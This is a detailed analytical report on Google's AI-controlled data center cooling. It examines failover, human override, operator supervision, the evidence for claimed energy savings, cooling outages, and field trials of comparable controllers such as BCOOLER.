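| Reason for leaving | What detects it | What takes over | What prevents a sudden change | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant breaks a safety limit | Monitoring of the plant | A "neutral state" or conventional control | A smooth transfer, or a hold at the last good settings | Gamble and Gao; Gao and colleagues; Luo and colleagues |
| The proposed settings jump or swing too much | Tests in the local control system | Conventional control | A hold at the last good settings | Gao and colleagues |
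| The site hears nothing from the cloud | A time limit at the site | Conventional control | No method given | Gao and colleagues |
| No action satisfies all the limits | The AI software | Conventional control | No method given | Luo and colleagues |
| Somebody decides to end AI control | A person | Conventional control | A "seamless" transfer at Google, with no method given | Gamble and Gao; Gao and colleagues; Luo and colleagues |

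BCOOLER lost control of the plant only when it violated a constraint by more than a set tolerance. Some tolerance was necessary because the conventional controller also broke some of the tightest limits, and there is little point in switching to a controller that will commit the same violation. For example, if the water had a limit of 45°F and a tolerance of 1°F, the AI would keep control at 45.8°F and lose it at 46.1°F, so the water would already be too warm when the conventional rules took over. Luo and colleagues do not give the tolerances they used.

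Unstable proposals are easier to deal with because the local control system rejects them before they reach the equipment, and the plant keeps running on earlier settings that passed the checks.

The site can use the heartbeat signal to detect a lost connection. The cloud sends new settings only every five minutes, so without a heartbeat the site would need more than five minutes to tell a broken link from an ordinary pause. A heartbeat every ten seconds would reveal a lost connection in well under a minute. Gao and colleagues do not specify how long the site should wait without a heartbeat before ending AI control. If the limit is too short, every brief network fault will end AI control, and if it is too long, the plant will run on old settings while the weather and server load change.

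A heartbeat shows only that the link works. If the software that chooses settings crashed while the program that sends the heartbeat kept running, a timer that restarts with every message would never run out. The site would need a second timer that restarts only when new settings arrive. In the patent, the plant also returns to conventional control when equipment fails or when the controller loses contact with other controllers or machines on the site.

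When a software bug or a conflict between constraints left BCOOLER with no permitted action to propose, it gave control back to the conventional rules. In the design by Gao and colleagues, the AI software could do the same by switching off "machine learning mode", a setting that both the AI system and an operator can change. Gamble and Gao do not mention what happens in this situation.

The local controller checks this mode setting before it evaluates any proposal. If that controller is at the data center, as in the patent's main example, an operator can end AI control even when the cloud software is malfunctioning. This is probably the override's most important feature, because that is when people most need to use it.

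Gamble and Gao also write that human override "will supersede any AI actions". They may mean only that an operator can leave AI control, or also that an operator can fix one setting, such as a pump speed during maintenance, while the AI controls the rest. In the second case, the AI would have to receive the fixed setting, or it would choose the other settings for a pump speed the plant was not using.

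### The neutral state and the smooth transfer

Gamble and Gao do not define the "neutral state" that the plant enters after a violation. The patent's closest equivalent is holding the plant at its "last known good" settings while conventional control takes over. This works well after a rejected proposal, because the plant was running normally a moment earlier.

Holding the settings is riskier after a violation. Suppose the servers need water at 44°F, and at 14:00 the AI chooses a setpoint of 48°F, which passes every check. At 14:20 a temperature in the building crosses its threshold, and AI control ends. The last settings to pass the checks include the 48°F setpoint, so holding them would keep warming the building. The software could return to the settings from before 14:00, but only if it could tell that the problem started then. If it can't, the hold should be very short.

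Google's neutral state could instead be a fixed setting that provides more cooling than the building needs. That would be safer after a violation but waste some energy after a false alarm. Gamble and Gao list the neutral state separately from the backup rules, which suggests it is an intermediate step, but they do not say how long the plant stays in it.

They are equally brief about the smooth transfer, which is meant "to prevent sudden changes to the system". Engineers commonly start such a transfer from the old controller's last values and move gradually towards the new controller's. Lowering a setpoint from 48°F to 44°F by half a degree a minute, for example, takes eight minutes. A gradual change is easier on the equipment, but a data center can overheat within minutes, so the transfer should be faster when the building is already warm than when the network link has failed but every temperature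 is normal. Chillers and pumps that only switch on or off cannot change gradually, but the software can start them one at a time.

The Trane trials provide the best public evidence that a plant can change controllers routinely. In each three-month trial, BCOOLER and the conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days. If the teams kept to that schedule, each plant went back to conventional control roughly 45 times, apart from any pauses. Luo and colleagues do not report any trouble from these planned changes.

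The published analysis excludes the two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects do not count in the other's results. This was the right choice for measuring energy savings. But problems from a bad handover would have appeared during those two hours, so the published results show little about how smooth the handovers were.

### Switching the AI back on

Conventional control was the default at the Trane sites. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the building's control system did not act on them until an operator flipped a switch. Both the BCOOLER team and Trane could shut BCOOLER off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, but only Trane could start or resume AI control, by flipping the switch.

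Luo and colleagues do not say whether Trane also had to flip the switch after an automatic exit. If control returned to the AI automatically, the plant could get stuck in a loop. Suppose the networks predict that an action will produce water at 44°F, but it actually produces water at 47°F. The water gets too warm, so conventional control takes over and cools it. Half an hour later every reading is normal, so the AI regains control and chooses the same action, because its networks have not changed. BCOOLER's networks learned from new data only once a day, so the loop could have continued until the next retraining.

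A manual switch prevents this and gives somebody a reason to look for the cause. But a one-minute network fault at night could leave the plant on less efficient rules until morning. For a cooling plant that draws 1,700 kilowatts under those rules, losing a 30% saving for eight hours would waste about 4,100 kilowatt-hours. That waste is acceptable after a safety violation, but after a brief loss of communication an automatic return would be reasonable.

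In the design by Gao and colleagues, the local controller switches to conventional control if a lost connection outlasts the time limit. Even in this case, it may take the more cautious option of also turning off machine learning mode. Gao and colleagues do not say who or what can turn the mode back on, and Gamble and Gao do not describe how one of Google's plants returns to AI control.

### What falling back assumes

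Conventional control is a good backup only if its rules can handle the state the AI leaves the plant in. Suppose the AI has switched off a chiller because its forecast shows cooler weather in two hours, and then the network link fails. Rules without a forecast will try to restart the chiller because it is hot now. A large chiller needs several minutes to start and reach full output, and a limit on how often it can switch on and off, like the two-hour limit at the Trane sites, could delay it further. The building would get warmer in the meantime, even though the AI's plan was sound and the rules were working correctly.

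Google's narrow operating range probably reduces this risk because it keeps the AI closer to settings that the rules can handle. If Google widens the range, as Gamble and Gao said it would, engineers should test the handover again from the new settings.

A faulty sensor can still be a problem after the plant returns to conventional control, because the conventional rules may rely on the same reading. If that reading looks normal, the plant might not leave AI control.

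The rules also have to keep up with changes in the building. Dan Fuenffinger, the Google operator, said in the 2018 announcement, "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does." This is a good reason to use the AI, but it is also a weakness in the backup. When a site replaces a chiller, the networks can learn from the new data, but an engineer has to update the rules by hand, and a program that seldom runs is easy to neglect. The Trane trials avoided this problem because engineers tuned the conventional rules beforehand, and the rules then ran the plant every other day.

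Staff also need to practice for rare emergencies. On Google's podcast, Peter Pellerzi described two kinds of drill at the company's data centers. In DiRT, staff simulate a disaster, and in ISON testing, they actually shut something off to see what happens.

In his best example of why this matters, staff at one site had calculated how often a diesel tanker would have to come to keep the backup generators running, but they hadn't included the time needed to get the truck through security, connect hoses and unload the fuel. When they practiced an emergency refueling, they found that a truck could pump at most 300 gallons a minute, so a full load of about 7,200 gallons took at least 24 minutes to unload.

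A cooling handover could produce similar surprises. Pellerzi does not say whether Google tests the handover by cutting off the AI. Operators can leave AI control whenever they like, so a site could easily schedule regular exits in different weather and record how warm the water gets.

Operators need to recognize when something is going wrong and know what the rules will do when they take over from the AI. They don't need to practice choosing settings by hand, because the rules do that. Pellerzi said that if you have to adjust the controls every two minutes, you "will lose your mind". The recommendation system gave operators regular practice in judging the AI's proposals, but an operator who joined after the change to direct control may never have had to approve or refuse one.

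### What an operator can judge

MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* reports that managers could see how confident the AI was in its proposed changes. That helps them supervise the plant, but the AI makes a new decision every five minutes, which leaves too little time to approve each one.

The confidence display may be less useful than it sounds, because a manager would see only actions that had already passed the uncertainty filter. If the display was based on ensemble disagreement, it would also miss errors that all the networks shared. Changes in confidence over time would be more informative than a single reading. A steady decline over an afternoon could mean that the plant was entering conditions poorly covered by the networks' training data.

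Operators can contribute more when they know something missing from the data. They may know that a technician is about to recalibrate a sensor, or hear a pump that sounds wrong. They can also see that the water is getting warmer and leave AI control before the water reaches its temperature limit. They can do all of this without understanding why the AI chose its settings.

A strange decision is much harder to judge while all the temperatures are still normal. The operator has to decide whether the AI has found something useful or made a mistake, and may not be able to tell from the plant's behavior for an hour or more.

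### Three strange decisions that turned out well

Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018), which carried the opening of a Data Center Knowledge article, gave the first public example shortly before Google's announcement. During a tornado watch, an official notice that tornadoes were possible, the AI changed the cooling settings at a Google data center in the Midwest. The operators found the change counterintuitive, but after looking more closely they concluded that it was the right way to save energy in those conditions.

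The excerpt does not identify the settings or explain why they worked. A likely reason is that storms can quickly change the temperature and humidity, which affect how well the cooling towers work. But saving energy may not be an operator's main concern during a tornado watch. If the storm might cut the power, it could be sensible to cool the water more than necessary beforehand, to give the building more time before it overheats. A careful operator might therefore refuse an action even if it is right for the AI's goal.

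The colder water that Fuenffinger described was easier to judge. When the outdoor air is cold, making water colder than usual takes little energy, even though it looks wasteful, and he said that it reduced the energy needed to cool the data center. Colder water also tends to keep temperatures further below their upper limits. Operators could therefore let the AI continue and watch the power meters with little risk, as long as the water did not get too cold for the equipment.

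Similarly, the conventional controller kept a constant setpoint for the water from the cooling towers, while BCOOLER chose lower setpoints on average. Luo and colleagues compared a few readings with similar weather, load, supply temperature and number of chillers running, and found that the lower setpoints coincided with lower total power. An operator with the same records could have made this comparison.

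Pellerzi's chiller story is the most difficult case. When he saw the AI reduce the refrigeration, his reaction was "what is it doing?" The AI was acting on a forecast for two hours later, and it would make 24 more decisions before that weather arrived. Unlike making colder water, reducing the refrigeration could have left the building too warm if the forecast or the networks had been wrong. An operator who saw the same forecast could have guessed the reason, but could not have confirmed until much later that the plan would work. Pellerzi found it "fascinating to watch", but he works on data center construction and did not say that the decision to intervene was his.

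### Careful supervision or learned trust

These stories support two different accounts of the override. In the more reassuring one, people noticed an odd decision, checked that the plant was still safe and did not intervene because they could leave AI control at any time. The tornado story fits this account best, because the operators examined the settings more closely. Although nobody used the override, it let them tolerate a strange decision long enough to learn from it.

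In the other account, people had seen so many strange decisions turn out well that they stopped expecting to understand them, so they would not have intervened whether the AI was right or wrong. Joe Kava told MIT Technology Review that managers trusted the earlier system and had few concerns about giving the AI more control. Their trust may have been well founded, since operators had spent two years vetting the system's recommendations, but it grew while people still approved each change.

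The AI was right in all three stories, so a watchful operator and a complacent one would both have left it alone. The stories therefore cannot show which account is closer to the truth. They are also weak evidence that the AI's strange decisions are usually sound. Even if half of those decisions were mistakes, three chosen at random would all be sound one time in eight, and these three were not chosen at random. They come from people explaining how well the system worked and from a news story with the same theme.

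Google has not published how often operators overrode the AI, why they did so or whether they were right. A count alone would be hard to interpret, because fewer overrides could mean that the AI was improving or that operators were paying less attention. Google could learn more from occasional drills that show operators a clearly wrong proposal, with the equipment set to ignore it, and measure how many operators try to stop it and how long they take.

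## What Google has disclosed about results at its own data centers

Google has published one measured result for direct AI control, a gain in energy efficiency. Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency, in kW/ton, was 12% better than "the historical baseline before AI control" when autonomous control launched, and around 30% better nine months later. If a plant drew 1,725 kilowatts under its old rules, a 12% improvement would reduce that to 1,518 kilowatts for the same amount of cooling, and a 30% improvement to about 1,208.

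Gamble and Gao's chart covers September 2017 to July 2018. Over that period, the change in kW/ton went from about −12% to −29%, while the number of training examples rose steadily from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. They say the chart demonstrates that these systems "get better over time with more data". That may be true, but any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will line up like this. The savings could also have grown because engineers fixed faults, operators relaxed some limits or the weather changed.

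### What the chart leaves open

The first line is labeled "Trailing twelve-month AI performance", so each point should be an average over the preceding year. Such an average rises gradually even after a sudden change. Suppose the recommendation system saved 12% every month before the launch, and direct control saved 32% every month after it. Three months after the launch, the average would be 17%, from three months at 32% and nine at 12%. It would reach 22% after six months and about 29% after ten. These figures match Google's line almost exactly, even though the controller in the example did not improve after its launch.

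Gamble and Gao do not explain how they calculated the average. If they included only the months since the launch, the rise reflects a real change in the monthly figures, but the first points use data from only a few weeks of autumn. The shaded band around the chart's line could represent variation between sites, variation between months or something else.

The baseline is ambiguous too. "Before AI control" could mean before the first recommendations in 2016 or before direct control in 2017. In the second case, the 30% would be in addition to whatever the recommendations had already saved.

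The number of sites the chart covers is not public. Google operated 15 data centers at the time, according to Heat Pumping Technologies' *Google puts cooling under AI control*. New sites may have joined during the ten months and changed the average savings. For example, if the first site saved 12% and a second one with older, cruder rules then joined and saved 48%, the average would rise to 30% without either site improving. Adding sites would also make the number of training examples grow faster.

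Weather can produce large apparent savings. Consider a plant without any AI that uses 0.70 kW/ton in the warm half of the year and 0.40 in the cold half, when it relies heavily on free cooling. If it delivers the same amount of cooling in each half, its average is 0.55. Each month in the cold half then looks 27% better than average, with no change to how the plant is run. Averaging over a full year removes most of this effect, but a mild year would still look like an improvement.

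Changes in server load and equipment can have similar effects. For example, kW/ton may fall because Google has added servers to a half-empty building whose chillers had been running nearly idle. Cleaning or replacing a chiller also lowers kW/ton. Gamble and Gao may have corrected for all of these effects, but they published no method. They also gave no figures for plants that stayed under conventional control during the same months, which would have shown how much kW/ton changed without the AI.

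Much of the 30% is still most likely a real saving. The figure is large for a plant that engineers had already tuned, and operators had seen similar methods work during the recommendation period. But nobody can tell from the chart whether the true saving was 20%, 30% or 35%.

### Why the 30% and the earlier 40% are not comparable

It is tempting to conclude that the AI saved less after Google gave it direct control, since Google (2016) had announced a cut of "up to 40 percent" for the recommendation system. The two figures measure different things. The earlier one is a reduction in the energy used for cooling, and the later one is a reduction in energy per ton of cooling:

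cooling energy = (kW/ton) × (tons of cooling) × (hours)

The percentage drop in kW/ton equals the percentage drop in power use only if the plant delivers the same amount of cooling before and after. Suppose a plant goes from 2,000 tons of cooling at 0.60 kW/ton to 2,500 tons at 0.42 kW/ton. Its kW/ton falls by 30%, but its power use falls by only 12.5%, from 1,200 to 1,050 kilowatts.

The 40% saving was measured by switching recommendations on and off at one site, while the 30% saving is a long-run average across several sites against a historical baseline. Direct control also had a narrower operating range, which would lower its savings even if it chose settings better. The two announcements therefore can't show whether direct control saved more or less than recommendations would have at the same plants.

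### What Google has published on each safeguard

There is much less evidence on safety than on energy. The table below lists what Google has disclosed about each of the eight safeguards and what kind of record would show how well the safeguard worked.

| Safeguard | What is public | What would show how well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | A short description, and a press report that managers could see the AI's confidence | The share of actions removed, and a comparison of predictions with measurements |
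| Two-layer verification | The order of the checks, and the fact that operators defined the cloud limits | The number of actions rejected by each check |
| Constant communication | One line | The number and length of lost connections |
| Continuous monitoring | One line | The number, size and length of violations under AI and conventional control |
| Automatic failover | One line | The number of failovers and their causes |
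| Smooth transfer | One line, and the word "seamlessly" | Temperatures and equipment starts after each handover |
| Rules and heuristics | A statement that the site's existing automation takes over | Hours spent on the backup rules, and results of drills |
| Human override | A statement that it is always available, and a few anecdotes | The number of overrides, the reasons for them and what happened next |

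Google's public statements contain none of the records in the last column. The patents and the BCOOLER paper explain how such safeguards can work but don't contain these records for Google's data centers either. Few companies publish such records, so their absence doesn't suggest that the results were bad.

The most revealing of these numbers may be how many actions the cloud software approved and the local control system then rejected, because each is a case where the second check caught something the first missed. If the local system rejected none in several years, its check may have been unnecessary or too weak, and testing it with forbidden settings would show which.

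A count of violations would need to be compared with the count under conventional control, which also broke some limits at the Trane sites. For example, if a data center's water was too warm for 20 hours in a year under AI control, that would be a poor result if conventional control had led to 5 such hours in similar weather, but a good one if it had led to 60.

Google probably already has the data to test whether the AI's confidence is well calibrated. The AI makes about 105,000 decisions a year at one site, each with a prediction that engineers can compare with later sensor readings.

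This test would cover only the actions that the plant carried out, because nobody can measure what would have happened after an action that the uncertainty filter removed. The number of removed actions would therefore show how strict the filter was, but not how often its removals were correct.

No outside audit of the controller's safety is public. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* covers selected 2025 environmental metrics from Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to Google's *Alphabet’s 2026 (FY2025) Environmental Indicators Assurance Letter* (2026), the outside assurance extends to some figures for greenhouse gas emissions, energy and water. This gives readers more reason to trust those figures, but it does not test whether a cooling controller stays within its limits.

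Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (2018) said that Google seemed to have done more rigorous studies since 2016, but that much of the data "remains unpublished".

### "Safely and dependably", with "fewer mistakes"

Google gave two general statements instead of numbers. In one, Gamble and Gao wrote that the system was "operating safely and dependably". They were in a position to know, and Google would have had strong reasons to stop using a controller that kept overheating buildings its services depend on. But they did not say what standard they had used. "Safely" could mean that no server was damaged, that no temperature limit was broken, or that the safeguards dealt with every violation, however many failovers that took.

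The other statement is from Dan Fuenffinger, the Google operator, who said that automation allowed "more granular actions at greater frequency, while making fewer mistakes" (Young, 2018, *Google reveals AI system taking charge of its data centres*). He also said that Google wanted to save energy "with less operator overhead", which supports the developers' account of why they automated the system.

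Fuenffinger was presumably comparing the new system with people carrying out recommendations by hand. People mistype numbers, miss a step or act on a recommendation after conditions have changed, and software avoids most of these errors. But software will also carry out unwise actions that an operator might have noticed and refused, and "fewer mistakes" may not cover those.

It is also unclear whether he meant fewer mistakes in total or fewer per action. Suppose operators carried out 10 recommendations a day and made a mistake in 1 of every 100, or one mistake every ten days. If the automated system makes 288 changes a day and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, its error rate per action is ten times lower, but it makes a mistake about every three and a half days. Each mistake may also be smaller, since more granular actions change less at a time. Without counts, his remark is useful as an experienced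 user's favorable impression, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

### Whether the system is still in use

Peter Pellerzi made the most recent direct statement about the system on Google's podcast, in an episode recorded in early 2025, a couple of weeks after a blackout across Chile. He said Google had been using machine learning to run its cooling plants "for several years" and described its behavior in the present tense. This is fair evidence that some form of AI control was in use at the time. Pellerzi said he was not the expert on this subject, and he did not say how many sites used AI control or how closely it resembled the system Google announced in 2018.

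Pellerzi recalled savings "between 15% and 40%", though he said he hated to give numbers. The 2016 announcement gave the same two percentages for a single result. Pellerzi had mentioned a public announcement just before giving the range, and he agreed when a host suggested that the figure was a PUE rating. He may have been remembering that one old result expressed in two ways, so his range is not good evidence of what the system was saving in 2025.

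Google's recent publications on energy contain little about the results of AI-controlled cooling. Google's *2025 Environmental Report* (2025) discusses using AI to make data center infrastructure more efficient, but its example, AlphaEvolve, doesn't involve cooling equipment. AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models write and improve computer programs. One of those programs helps schedule computing work and recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The report's passage on energy efficiency mentions "smart temperature and lighting controls", which could include the AI controller or refer only to ordinary building automation.

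A year later, *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) set out Google's case that AI can do the environment more good than harm. Its sections on efficiency and cooling do not mention the controller that cut cooling energy by 30%, though it would seem an obvious example. They discuss more efficient chips and models, and how Google chooses between water and air cooling at each site. The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) and the company's data center page, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, do not mention the controller either.

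Google may be silent because it has stopped using the controller, replaced it, or come to regard it as too routine a part of running a plant to announce. Pellerzi's remarks make the first explanation less likely for early 2025, but they do not rule it out for late 2026.

The average PUE of Google's data centers can't confirm the savings from AI control either. It was 1.09 in 2024, the first time in six years it was below 1.10, and 1.09 again in 2025. At a PUE of 1.10, if cooling makes up about 40% of the overhead, as the 2016 figures suggest, a 30% cut in cooling energy would lower PUE by about 0.01. That matches the drop from 1.10 to 1.09, but newer buildings, better electrical equipment or a cooler year could also have caused it. The drop also came several years after the 2018 announcement.

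The plants have also changed. Pellerzi described chips that need several times as much power as those of ten years earlier, and said Google had spent about seven years learning to cool them with liquid piped directly to the chip. Even if Google still uses the same controller, the savings and failure rates from 2018 may not apply to these plants.

### Google's reports on cooling failures

Cooling has failed at sites that run Google's cloud services, and the company publishes detailed reports on major outages. The best-known failure was in London on 19 July 2022, during a heat wave that reached 40.3°C (104.5°F) in parts of the UK. According to Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022), several redundant cooling systems in one data center failed at the same time, and the building could not stay at a safe temperature.

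Engineers began to assess their options about half an hour after the first alert. Google shut down some customers' low-priority virtual machines to reduce the heat, and three and a half hours after the alert it powered down the affected part of the site. The cooling was working again about four hours later. Most services took until the next morning to recover, and the last few virtual machines were back 35 hours after the power-down.

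The report attributes the outage to the equipment failures and the heat. It does not say which parts failed, or whether AI or conventional control was choosing the settings that day. It promises "followup AIs", where "AIs" stands for "action items". Google also promised a detailed analysis of the cooling failure and an audit of cooling equipment across the data centers that house its cloud.

Oracle's London data center failed in the same heat wave. IT Brew reports that Oracle blamed cooling units that the heat had pushed beyond their limits. Extreme heat can evidently make a cooling plant fail even where Google's software isn't involved. But this doesn't rule out that Google's controller, if it was running, made a difference in London.

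A more recent failure occurred in the Netherlands on 15 July 2026, in a building run by another company. Google Cloud (2026) traced it to a voltage drop lasting three milliseconds. The drop knocked the chiller controller offline, so it never signaled the chilled-water pumps to restart. The chillers still had power but shut down because no water was flowing through them. Construction work had made the backup cooling unavailable. Some network switches were above 60°C (140°F) after about 40 minutes, and the hall reached 44°C (111°F) after two hours. The water started circulating again once somebody switched the pumps from automatic to manual.

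This report also contains no information on whether AI control was involved. The failure is still relevant to Google's safeguards because a site that leaves AI control depends on conventional controllers like this one to restart pumps and chillers, and those controllers can fail. Here the remedy was a manual mode that did not need the failed controller.

Another incident in London, on 20 October 2026, was a power failure rather than a cooling failure. Google Cloud's *Multiple services were experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) identifies the control fault precisely. The site normally had two electricity feeds, but staff had disconnected one for repairs. When the other failed, the controller should have started the backup generators. However, its sensor was on the wrong side of the open circuit breaker, so it detected voltage on the disconnected feed and treated the site as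 powered. The backup controller ran the same program and used the same sensors, so it failed in the same way.

Staff then tried to switch the site to another supply remotely, but the controller blocked the switch because of the same false reading. By the time they connected a standby supply, the batteries, which lasted about five minutes, had run out. An override that passes through a faulty controller may fail when people need it. Google has not said whether an operator's command to leave AI control depends on any of the same sensors or software as the AI.

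These reports are not evidence that the cooling AI caused an outage, but they don't rule it out either. They also cover only failures that affected cloud customers, so they would not include a case in which the AI let the water get too warm and conventional control cooled it before customers were affected.

### Why a record without known accidents says little

No accident is publicly known to have resulted from Google's AI cooling control. How reassuring that is depends on how long the system has been running. Suppose serious accidents happen at random, at an average rate of r a year at each site. The chance of seeing none in n site-years is

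P(no accidents) = e^(−r × n)

This probability falls to 5% when r × n is about 3, so a clean record rules out only accident rates above 3/n, with 95% confidence. Google has not published n, so the table below uses three hypothetical values.

| AI control in use | Site-years | Highest accident rate consistent with no accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sites for 1 year | 2 | 1.5 a year at each site |
| 5 sites for 3 years | 15 | 1 every 5 years at each site |
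| 15 sites for 8 years | 120 | 1 every 40 years at each site |

The first row would offer almost no reassurance, and the last would be respectable, though even one serious overheating in 40 years may be too many for a large data center. These calculations also assume that there were no accidents, but outsiders know only that Google has not reported any.

The AI's hours in control need to include difficult ones. If it returned the plant to conventional control whenever the weather was unusual, it could run for years without an accident and still never have handled a severe heat wave. A total of site-years would not show this, so a useful record would give the number of the hottest and busiest hours when the AI was in control.

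Near misses would give information much sooner than accidents. Suppose the last safeguard at each of two sites fails to stop 1 in 100 of the dangerous situations that reach it, and that one such situation occurs each year at the first site and 30 at the second. The first site has a 99% chance of avoiding an accident that year and the second has a 74% chance, so both will probably have clean records after one year. But the second site's failover log would already have about 30 times as many entries as the first's.

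## Measured results from comparable cooling controllers

The Trane trials are the most detailed public test of a controller like Google's. They compared BCOOLER with conventional control at the same plants over the same months. Google's 2018 announcement did not include such a comparison. Live tests in data centers have been shorter or less fully reported, but some used safety metrics that Google could also publish.

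### How the Trane trials worked

The first site was a university chiller plant that cools several campus buildings, and the second was a building with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, at a time of year when the weather ranges from cool to warm. The published breakdown by weather covers 19 July to 1 November 2021.

BCOOLER and the conventional controller ran each plant on alternate days, so in any two weeks each controller ran once on every day of the week. This matters because a campus or a shopping center needs different amounts of cooling on weekdays and weekends. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover, which leaves roughly 1,000 hours for each controller at each site, less any pauses.

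One controller could still have had better weather than the other by luck. Luo and colleagues therefore sorted the hours into bands of outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers only within the same band, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands in which the plant spent more time. These invented figures show why that helps:

| | Mild hours | Hot hours |
|---|---|---|
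| Conventional control | 300 kW | 900 kW |
| BCOOLER | 255 kW | 855 kW |
| Saving | 15% | 5% |

If BCOOLER ran for 600 mild hours and 400 hot ones, and conventional control ran for 400 mild hours and 600 hot ones, BCOOLER's average power would be 495 kilowatts and the conventional controller's 660. The apparent saving would be 25%, mostly because of the weather. Comparing the two controllers separately in mild and hot hours gives savings of 15% and 5% respectively, for an average of 10%.

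Even 10% could overstate the electricity saved. Over one mild hour and one hot hour, BCOOLER saves 90 of 1,200 kilowatt-hours, or 7.5%, because the larger percentage applies to the hour that uses less power. Luo and colleagues do not say whether they averaged percentages or kilowatts. Their method also has to leave out conditions that only one controller faced, so if the trial had a single extremely hot day, that day would not count.

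### Savings of 9% and 13%

BCOOLER cut the plant's energy use by about 9% at the university and 13% at the mixed-use building. Rawat considers this good evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that two field experiments are not a broad, lasting rollout.

The savings are conservative estimates. Engineers had tuned the conventional rules before the trials, so BCOOLER would probably have saved more at an average plant. Its results also include exploratory decisions, some of which presumably wasted energy. But specialists from three companies watched BCOOLER more closely than they would at an ordinary site, fixing its software and relaxing its limits during the trials. Luo and colleagues give no margin of error for either figure.

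The paper charts the cumulative saving over time for one site, where it grew during the trial. The paper gives three possible reasons: the networks had more data, the team fixed software faults, and the fall weather left more room for improvement.

BCOOLER saved the most energy in cool weather and at low load, but it still did better than the conventional rules when the weather was hot or the load was high. Luo and colleagues suggest that a controller has few choices when equipment is running close to its maximum. For example, if a hot afternoon requires every chiller and tower, the controller can gain little by changing how the work is divided.

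A plant in a hot climate might therefore save less over a full year than these trials suggest. The pattern also suggests that an operator could improve safety by using conventional control during the hottest hours, when a plant has the least spare capacity to recover from a mistake. There are few such hours in a year, so the operator would give up only a small part of the annual saving.

### Whether BCOOLER kept within its limits

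Luo and colleagues published how well each controller met each observation constraint, such as limits on water temperature, in one of the two trials. BCOOLER met the constraints most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller. Both controllers broke some limits that the team had set too tight.

This is good evidence that BCOOLER did not save energy simply by letting the building get warmer than its managers allowed.

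The time a controller spends outside a limit is only part of its safety record, because it doesn't show how far the limit was exceeded. Water that is 0.2°F too warm for ten hours counts as a much longer violation than water that is 6°F too warm for 20 minutes, although the second is more worrying. The published results are also averages over a whole trial, so they don't show whether violations were concentrated in hot weather, when the equipment was near its maximum. Luo and colleagues broke down the energy savings by temperature and load, and the same breakdown for violations would have shown whether BCOOLER did worse than the old rules in the most difficult hours.

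### The untested uncertainty filter

The conventional controller met the limits about as often as BCOOLER did, without neural networks or an uncertainty filter. The trials therefore can't show how much the filter contributed. Without it, BCOOLER might have broken many more limits, or the limits on settings and the rules for choosing the number of chillers might have been enough to prevent that.

Researchers usually determine how much one part of a system contributes by removing it and measuring what changes, a test called an ablation. Luo and colleagues ran no ablations because their trials were too short to test several versions of the controller.

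BCOOLER ran for about 45 days in each trial. Testing a version without the filter for as long would have extended each trial from three months to four and a half. Luo and colleagues list eight other measures they added to handle problems at the sites. At that rate, removing each of these in turn, as well as the filter, would have taken more than a year at each site. Facility managers might also have refused to let a controller run without one of its safeguards.

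A simpler test would have been to record, at every decision, which action the software would have chosen if it had ignored the disagreement between the networks. In 45 days, that would have produced about 13,000 comparisons without any risk to the plant. If the two choices were almost always the same, the filter could not have mattered much. If they often differed, engineers could have looked at which limits were involved, although they still would not have known whether the rejected actions would have caused violations.

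### How far the results apply to Google's data centers

BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to that of Google's controller, but BCOOLER had more settings to choose, more constraints and less steady demand. With fewer settings and steadier demand, the same amount of data covers the usual conditions more thoroughly, so the networks in Google's controller should predict more accurately and disagree less. Google's filter may therefore have rejected fewer actions than BCOOLER's. But steady demand also gives the networks few examples of sudden change. If Google moved a large amount of computing work to another site, that site's controller might face a jump in load that was rare in its data.

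Errors also have more serious consequences in a data center than at the Trane sites, where the plants mainly kept people comfortable and small violations were acceptable. Meeting the limits "most of the time" would be a poor standard for a data center. The finding that BCOOLER did about as well as conventional control is more relevant to Google than how often it met the limits, as long as the data center's conventional rules are already safe enough.

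The savings are hard to compare. Google's 30% is measured against past performance, while the 9% and 13% come from running the controller and freshly tuned rules on alternate days. The gap could come from the baselines, the weather or Google's system having learned for longer, so it does not show that Google's controller was better.

### Google's server-floor controller

The 2018 tests by Lazic and colleagues took place in a large data center, but they used Google's separate predictive controller for the fans and water valves on the server floor.

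Lazic and colleagues compared three versions of their own controller. They also ran it for one day with the same type of temperature target as the existing local controllers, and compared it with a week of ordinary operation. The cost of fan power and water was 18% lower by the formula the controller was designed to minimize, but only 6% lower in actual money. Another version, which directly controlled the air temperature in front of the servers, cost about 9% less than the local controllers. The researchers say that precise figures would need longer experiments.

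On the first measure, the new controller cost 12% more than the old ones when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded, but 31% less when the water was warmer and the load was high. It probably saved more at high load because the local controllers on the server floor had worked independently, so some units could run at full capacity while others did little. Controlling the units together fixes this, which matters more when there is more heat to remove. BCOOLER showed the opposite pattern, saving least at high load. Its results are the better guide to Google's plant-level AI, which controls much the same equipment.

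The software limited the fans and valves, used median sensor readings, and compared its predictions with later measurements. When a prediction error exceeded twice the usual noise, it used that example to update its model. Lazic and colleagues do not mention an alarm based on these errors or an automatic fallback.

They reported how close the plant stayed to its targets instead of counting violations. In the comparison with the local controllers, both temperature and pressure were close to their targets in about 74% of the data for each system. For temperature, "close" meant within 0.25°C (0.45°F). The cost comparison uses only those readings, so it excludes about a quarter of the data, including any periods when the floor was much too warm.

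### A commercial data center in China

The longest of these data-center tests with detailed published results began in January 2024. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that ran for more than 2,000 hours in two server rooms used by a large Chinese video-sharing website. Like the controller that Lazic and colleagues tested, it set the fan speeds and water valves of the units that cool the air.

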